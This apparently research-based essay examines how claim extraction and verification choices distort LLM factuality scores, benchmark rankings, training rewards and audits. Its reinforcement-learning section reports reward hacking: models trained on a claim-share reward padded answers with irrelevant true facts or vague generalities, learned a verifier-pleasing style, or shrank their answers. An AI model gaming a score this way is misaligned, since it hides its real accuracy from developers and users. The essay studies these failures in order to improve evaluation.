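The sentence-labelling prompt has a category for text that needs no source, such as greetings, opinions and disclaimers. But these error rates don't separate mistakes about what needs a source from the judge's other mistakes. A sound response could fail because the judge treated a disclaimer as a claim or because it misread the document.

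The prompt can still determine the score. About 87% of the test responses were sound. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4o would pass roughly 98% of them with the first prompt, 76% with the second and 55% with the third. Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt by macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising sound and unsound responses but doesn't ensure that the pass rate is right.

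*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version, which keeps the requests and the pass rule but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly modified prompt. The paper tested the judges on 320 responses with human labels. Two rows in the GPT-5 results below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| GPT-5 as judge | Old prompt | New prompt |
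|---|---|---|
| Sound responses failed | 7% | 27% |
| Unsound responses passed | 72% | 32% |
| All responses passed (people passed 79%) | 88% | 64% |
| Macro F1 | 62% | 65% |

The new prompt catches far more unsound responses, but it also fails more than a quarter of the sound ones. The old prompt made the score about ten points too high, and the new one makes it about 15 points too low.

As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash fails 17% of sound responses with the new prompt. If both judges' error rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all sound would score about 78%. The best grounding score that Cheng and colleagues report is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gap between that score and 100% may therefore be judge error, although the error rates could differ for a model that writes more clearly than those tested.

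### Partial credit

Liu and colleagues' TriQua gives credit for the correct parts of a claim. It divides each claim into a core statement and its qualifiers, such as a date or a condition, and counts each as one unit. In their example, a sentence gives France's population as 64.5 million with two qualifiers, "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments", so it has three units. If only the year is wrong, TriQua gives the sentence 2/3, while a system that scores whole claims gives it zero.

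TriQua also counts repeated units only once. If a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, TriQua may extract a separate claim for each trophy and attach the club to both. Without this correction, the club would count twice.

Both features brought the system's scores closer to human scores in the test on ChatGPT's biographies. The average error was 7.9–8.5 percentage points, depending on which of five models ran the system. It rose to 9.2–10.1 points when Liu and colleagues scored whole claims, and to 8.2–8.8 points when they counted repeats.

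Partial credit reduces the penalty when an extractor adds one wrong detail to a correct claim, but it can also be too generous. TriQua can treat the source of a statement as a qualifier, so an answer that attributed Ruiz's words to the mayor might get half marks for a false quotation. Each qualifier also adds a unit, so detailed claims count for more than simple ones, although a long list of details may matter less to the reader than a short answer.

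### Weighting claims by importance

An alternative is to weight each claim and compute the score as the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Trivial and spurious claims would have little effect if their weights were close to zero.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows why weighting all claims equally is a problem. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions, then changed or removed the most important piece of information in each answer. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. A language model also labelled each extracted claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question.

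The results below are for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims equal | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Getting the main point wrong lowered FActScore by only six points, but it lowered the share of supported vital claims by 24 points. Neither measure detected a missing key fact.

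The last measure is an all-or-nothing rule, but it checks only the vital claims. The original answers averaged 22 claims, about four of them vital. A verifier with a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each claim would fail about 36% of sound answers if it checked all 22 claims, and 8% if it checked only the four vital ones. The measure still flagged 45% of the original answers, and the published totals don't show how many of those had real errors.

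For open-ended requests, such as one for a biography, importance is harder to define. The language model labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and falsifying the key fact lowered the proportion of supported vital claims by only seven percentage points. Wanner and colleagues do not settle how to set numerical weights. They tried giving each claim less weight than the one ranked above it, but they consider that assumption too strong for most cases.

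*MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to facts that appear in more of several models' reference answers. This avoids having a model rate each claim, but it could give a high weight to a popular misconception and would give a low weight to a crucial fact found in only one model's answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies importance to recall by testing whether an answer includes the most important reference facts. That would detect omissions, which weights on extracted claims can't do.

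Weights also can't correct a missed claim. If the extractor keeps only the three plain statements from the Harwick answer, the score is 100% with any set of weights, however important the inspections are.

### Can the extractor change which model wins?

Extraction errors can change how models rank only if they affect the models differently. If every model's answers had the same number of real claims and the same extraction errors, a model with a higher correct score would also have a higher measured score, so the errors would change the gaps between models but not their order.

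Spurious claims can easily change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model has a correct score of 80% but adds enough polite remarks to produce 20 spurious claims per 100 real ones, and the evidence supports a fifth of the spurious claims. Its measured score is 70%, so a terser model with a correct score of 75% and no spurious claims would score higher.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. It scored the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, with seven methods of extracting claims. GPT-4 scored highest with six of the methods and third highest with PredPatt, which splits sentences by their grammar before a language model cleans up the results. The average score across models ranged from 24.1% with PredPatt to 35.3% with FActScore's own method.

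They then removed every extracted claim that the original sentence didn't support and recalculated the scores. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | FActScore's method | After removal | PredPatt | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9% | 62.0% | 35.6% | 43.8% |
| ChatGPT | 52.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% | 45.1% |
| Alpaca 65B | 46.9% | 47.6% | 36.5% | 39.4% |
| Alpaca 13B | 40.8% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 31.3% |
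| Alpaca 7B | 36.9% | 36.8% | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.1% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 29.3% |

PredPatt produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported 83% of the claims it extracted from GPT-4's biographies, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B's. Removing the unsupported claims moved GPT-4 from third to second among the 12 models. With claims extracted by FActScore's method, the same step moved Vicuna 13B from eighth to fifth.

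GPT-4's score with FActScore's method rose by six points, although the filter removed only about 1% of its claims. If the score were based on all the claims together, removing so few would raise it by less than a point. Refusals probably explain the difference. The data included answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and such an answer scores zero if the extractor turns it into unsupported claims. Once the filter removes those claims, the answer probably drops out of the average. Alpaca 65B's score barely changed, perhaps because it seldom refused. If this explanation is right, counting refusals as claims made GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B look like nine points instead of 14.

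Even without PredPatt, some models with adjacent ranks swapped places. Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by 3.8 points with one language-model extractor and trailed it by 0.4 with another, so a lead of a few points can depend on the extraction prompt. These models date from 2023, and rankings of current models may be more or less stable.

The measurement is also somewhat noisy. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half of the responses produced the same list of claims both times. Filtering out irrelevant claims affected some training methods more than others. For methods that produced long responses, it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions.

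Changing the verifier can also alter a ranking. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared automatic rankings of six systems with rankings based on human labels, and found that even the better evaluators typically made one to three ordering errors. On the public part of the first FACTS benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when it was the judge and fourth with either of the other judges. Those rankings included responses that didn't answer the request. When the judges excluded such responses, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from first place overall to second. A developer comparing two models with similar scores should therefore rescore both with a second extractor and a second verifier, changing one at a time to see which affects the order.

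## What happens when the scores are used for oversight

When two models have similar scores, a developer can rescore them and look into any difference. When a program acts on every score automatically, as in training or filtering, no one makes this check before the score is used. Readers of a published score seldom have the answers it was based on, so they can't rescore them.

### Two rewards for factual answers

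In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chen and colleagues compared two of these scoring methods, called rewards, on Qwen3, a family of open models. One uses VeriScore to extract an answer's claims and calculate the share that web pages support. The other, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, scores the whole answer without extracting claims. It gives 0 if a verifier finds that retrieved passages contradict the answer and 1 otherwise.

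The training prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages in advance, and the model wrote eight answers. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limited side effects. The table gives the results for the model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
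| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

The binary reward did slightly better than the VeriScore reward on long answers, even though the test used the VeriScore reward's extraction prompt. The gap was wider for a model half the size (46.9% against 37.7%).

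The larger model lost 12 points of answer quality when it trained on VeriScore. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. They found that a model can do this by adding true but irrelevant facts, or by replacing details with trivially true general statements.

Claim extraction was probably only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for VeriScores above 50% and 0 for those below, and quality still suffered. In another variant, the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in a style that the verifier scored highly. The better result seems to require both checking the whole answer and giving it a yes-or-no score.

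Training on the binary reward also made answers shorter. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model learned to write very short answers with little information.

On short questions, the binary reward gives "I don't know" a score of 1. In a test on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55% of them. Its accuracy on the others rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had learned when to abstain without losing knowledge.

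The verifier still has to decide what an answer claims, but its mistakes have different effects. A stray update date doesn't affect the reward if no passage contradicts it. The verifier is instructed to count wrong speakers and wrong causes as errors, so the model should lose its reward for a false quotation. However, an invented detail goes unpenalized if the retrieved passages don't mention the subject, and the model loses the whole reward if the verifier wrongly flags one error.

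### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, propose Dual-Fact Alignment, a method whose reward also depends on how much an answer covers. Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times. An extractor lists the verifiable claims in those answers, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. After duplicates and unimportant claims are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for the prompt.

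During training, a program marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. It then calculates two scores:

recall = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted)

A third score covers claims that aren't on the checklist. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to rate how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The program averages the ratings.

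The fixed checklist makes it harder for a model to raise its score by saying less. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, Li and colleagues found that rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, while their own method achieved the best balance between the two.

Extraction errors can still raise the reward. Suppose an answer is consistent with six of ten checklist items, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 86%. If the extractor skips the false statement because it contains "may", the contradicted item counts as omitted, so precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 60%. Mistakes in the checklist also last throughout training. If the extractor misses an implied claim in all eight original answers, no answer will ever get credit for including it.

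The method also needs a rule for answers with no extracted claims. The third score for such an answer is 0 in the basic version and 1 in a variant that rates only claims missing from the checklist. An honest "I don't know" could therefore be penalized or rewarded because of a rule that few readers would notice.

### What the incentives suggest about hedges

A short calculation shows how a reward based on the share of supported claims treats doubtful statements. Suppose S of an answer's C claims have support, and the model could add one more claim with a probability *q* of being supported. The expected score would change from S/C to

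(S + *q*) ÷ (C + 1),

which is higher only if *q* is greater than S/C.

An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%. Adding a claim with a 30% chance of support lowers the expected score to 75.5%. If the extractor removes hedges, as Chen and colleagues' prompt does, hedging the claim with "may" doesn't change the score, and the model scores best by leaving the claim out. This would discourage some useful warnings, such as telling an engineer about a 30% chance that two cables had weakened.

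If the extractor skips hedged statements, the model can add a hedged warning without lowering its score. It would score best by stating a claim plainly when the claim has more than an 80% chance of being supported and hedging it otherwise. Users would partly want this, but the fact-checker would also miss invented possibilities and any quoted or implied statements that the extractor skips.

Under the binary reward, any statement that might contradict a source lowers the chance of getting a 1, however likely it is to be true. The only incentive to keep such a statement is the penalty for drifting from the original model. This is consistent with the fall in claims per biography and the very short answers when the penalty was weak.

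The experiments support parts of this reasoning: a model can learn to write the kinds of claims that score well, and to express doubt selectively when the reward allows it. But Chen and colleagues didn't count hedges or quotations before and after training, so their results can't show whether the model moved doubtful content into forms that the extractor skips. A direct test would train copies of one model with rewards that differ only in how they treat hedges, and have people count and check the hedged and quoted statements.

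### Filtering answers before users see them

Google Cloud designed its grounding service to return a result in less than half a second, so that a chatbot can check each answer before showing it. The service cites a source for a sentence only when its confidence reaches the citation threshold, which is 0.6 by default. Google Cloud suggests using this threshold to filter out answers that probably contain hallucinations. It gives no cut-off for the overall support score, so the developer has to decide when an answer fails.

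One possible rule is to reject answers with a support score below 0.8. Another is to reject any answer in which a checked sentence has no citation. The table compares the two rules, assuming the score is the share of checked sentences that have support.

| Answer | Score | Reject below 0.8 | Reject if any checked sentence lacks a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supported sentences and "Here is what I found", wrongly checked | 0.75 | Rejected | Rejected |
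| Nineteen supported sentences and the same introduction, wrongly checked | 0.95 | Shown | Rejected |
| Nine supported sentences and one invented fact | 0.90 | Shown | Rejected |
| Nine supported sentences and one invented fact, wrongly exempted | 1.00 | Shown | Shown |

The score rule lets an invented fact through when the rest of the answer is long enough. The citation rule catches that fact, but it can also block a sound answer of any length because of a single polite sentence. Neither rule catches an invented fact in a sentence that the service exempts from checking.

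Retrying after a rejection makes these exemptions more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question, and each answer it invents has a 5% chance of passing because the service exempts the false sentence. If the chatbot makes up to ten independent attempts, the user has about a 40% chance of seeing an invented answer.

Wrong rejections are harder to notice because users never see the blocked answers. A developer who doesn't save them can't find out how many were sound.

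### Published hallucination rates

Chen and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of extracted claims that are incorrect, a definition taken from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a claim, which in their study depends on the extraction prompt. They also count a claim as incorrect when ten short passages fail to support it. Another developer could make different choices on both points, and so publish a different rate for the same answers under the same definition.

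Consistent extraction mistakes can distort comparisons between models, even a comparison of one model before and after training. Suppose an extractor adds three spurious claims, all unsupported, to every biography in Chen and colleagues' test. The table uses the average claim counts from that test.

| Supported claims | Before training | After binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without spurious claims | 8.8 of 30.0 = 29% | 8.6 of 13.6 = 63% |
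| With three spurious claims | 8.8 of 33.0 = 27% | 8.6 of 16.6 = 52% |

The same three mistakes lower the original model's score by about three points and the trained model's by 11, so the measured improvement shrinks from 34 points to 25. The bias would be even less consistent if training also changed how often the model wrote disclaimers or hedges.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) provides a real comparison for testing the reply. The researchers gave coding agents a short summary of each of 51 research papers, along with its tables, figures and references, and had the agents write the full paper. GPT-5.4 extracted the "concrete and verifiable claims" from the agents' papers and compared them with the originals. A second model then rechecked every claim it had marked as a contradiction.

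Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 10.4 major contradictions per paper. OpenAI's Codex averaged 10.2 with GPT-5 and 3.0 with GPT-5.4. Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were real errors. They didn't measure how many errors the system missed because that would take too much work. They argue that precision alone is a reliable basis for comparing models.

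That argument holds only if the system misses a similar share of each model's errors. Suppose it finds 90% of the errors in Claude Code's papers but only 85% of those in papers by Codex with GPT-5. The true averages would then be about 11.6 and 12.0, which reverses the order. GPT-5.4's lead is much more secure, because to explain it, the system would have to be about three and a half times as good at finding Claude Code's errors as GPT-5.4's. Some difference in detection is plausible, since GPT-5.4 extracted the claims from its own papers and may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. The second model couldn't correct this because it received only the flagged claims.

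Counting contradictions also penalises agents that make more claims. Claude Code's papers scored 3.86 out of 5 for covering the content of the originals, against 3.59 for Codex with GPT-5.4, so some of Claude Code's extra errors may come from making more claims.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google Search, which returned an AI summary for 7,583 of them. They excluded 80 summaries with no extracted claims and 12 that cited only social media, and checked 98,020 claims from the rest. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. No cited page mentioned the information in 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

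Missed claims were the extractor's main weakness. In the 100 summaries that annotators reviewed, it left out 273 facts, which gives a recall of 83%. Even in the example that Xu and colleagues print, the extracted list includes the other channels showing the NFL Draft but omits ESPN, which the summary names first.

These gaps make the headline rate less certain. If the recall in the sample holds for the whole audit, the extractor missed about 19,000 facts. The true unsupported rate would be about 9% if the cited pages supported all the missed facts, and nearly 15% if they failed to support a third.

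The rate also excludes speculation and advice to the reader, because the extraction prompt leaves them out. Health summaries had the highest rate of supported claims, at 94.8%, but the audit didn't check their advice, which may matter more to the reader than their facts.

The evidence was also incomplete because Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites. They calculate that the unsupported rate could fall to 5.3% if those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the summaries that cited them. This possible error is larger than the likely effect of the missed claims, so a better extractor alone wouldn't make the rate precise.

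### Planted errors in medical answers

An auditor who plants errors knows what a fact-checker should find. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied medical answers written by a language model and put one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in each copy. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

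The main test was of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the original and altered answers got the same score in 58% of 1,921 pairs. The altered answer scored higher in another 11%.

Farrow and colleagues then ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. They excluded two kinds of error in which text is missing.

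| Stage | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| In the altered answers | 380 |
| Extracted as a checkable claim | 337 (89%) |
| Also marked as unsupported | 295 (78%) |

The extractor missed 43 errors and the verifier missed another 42, so a better verifier could have caught only about half of these. The extractor found every invented study and every wrong treatment. It did worst on advice to seek urgent care for a minor condition, where it missed 13 of 36 errors, perhaps because it classified some of them as advice with nothing to check.

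The fact-checker also marked original text as unsupported in 55% of the pairs. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of these could be real errors. Still, the difference between 78% and 55% is much smaller than you would expect from the detection rate alone.

The researchers also tried another medical fact-checker, MedScore, but it extracted about 170 claims per answer, compared with 36 for their own system. Checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

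### Safeguards

Anyone who publishes a grounding score should also publish the extraction prompt, the model that ran it and the rule for inconclusive claims. Xu and colleagues release their prompts, data and code, so another team could rerun the audit with different rules. Keeping the rules secret doesn't always prevent gaming, because training on a score can teach a model to exploit its rules even if no person has read them. If developers worry that published rules make a test easier to game, the evaluator can keep the test questions private.

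The score should come with a list of the sentences the fact-checker skipped and the reason for skipping each one. The Harwick answer gets 100% if the extractor keeps only plain statements. A fuller result would be "3 of 3 claims supported, 4 of 6 sentences unchecked", which would warn a reader that the score covers little of the answer.

People should review samples of both the extracted claims and the skipped text. The samples can be fairly small unless the score is very close to perfect. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen skipped sentences and finds no checkable claim, the true share of skipped sentences that contain one is probably below 1%, but if the reviewer reads only 100, it could still be about 3%.

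When comparing models, the reviewers should measure missed claims separately for each one. They should also repeat the review after training, since training may change a model's style. A developer who trains on one extractor's scores should evaluate the result with a different extraction prompt, so that the evaluation doesn't miss all the same claims.

Auditors could make these reviews more precise by planting errors. They could write the same false claim as a plain statement, with a hedge, inside a quotation and as a presupposition, then count how many versions reach the verifier. To test a filter, they could insert the claim into greetings and list introductions and see whether the service exempts it.
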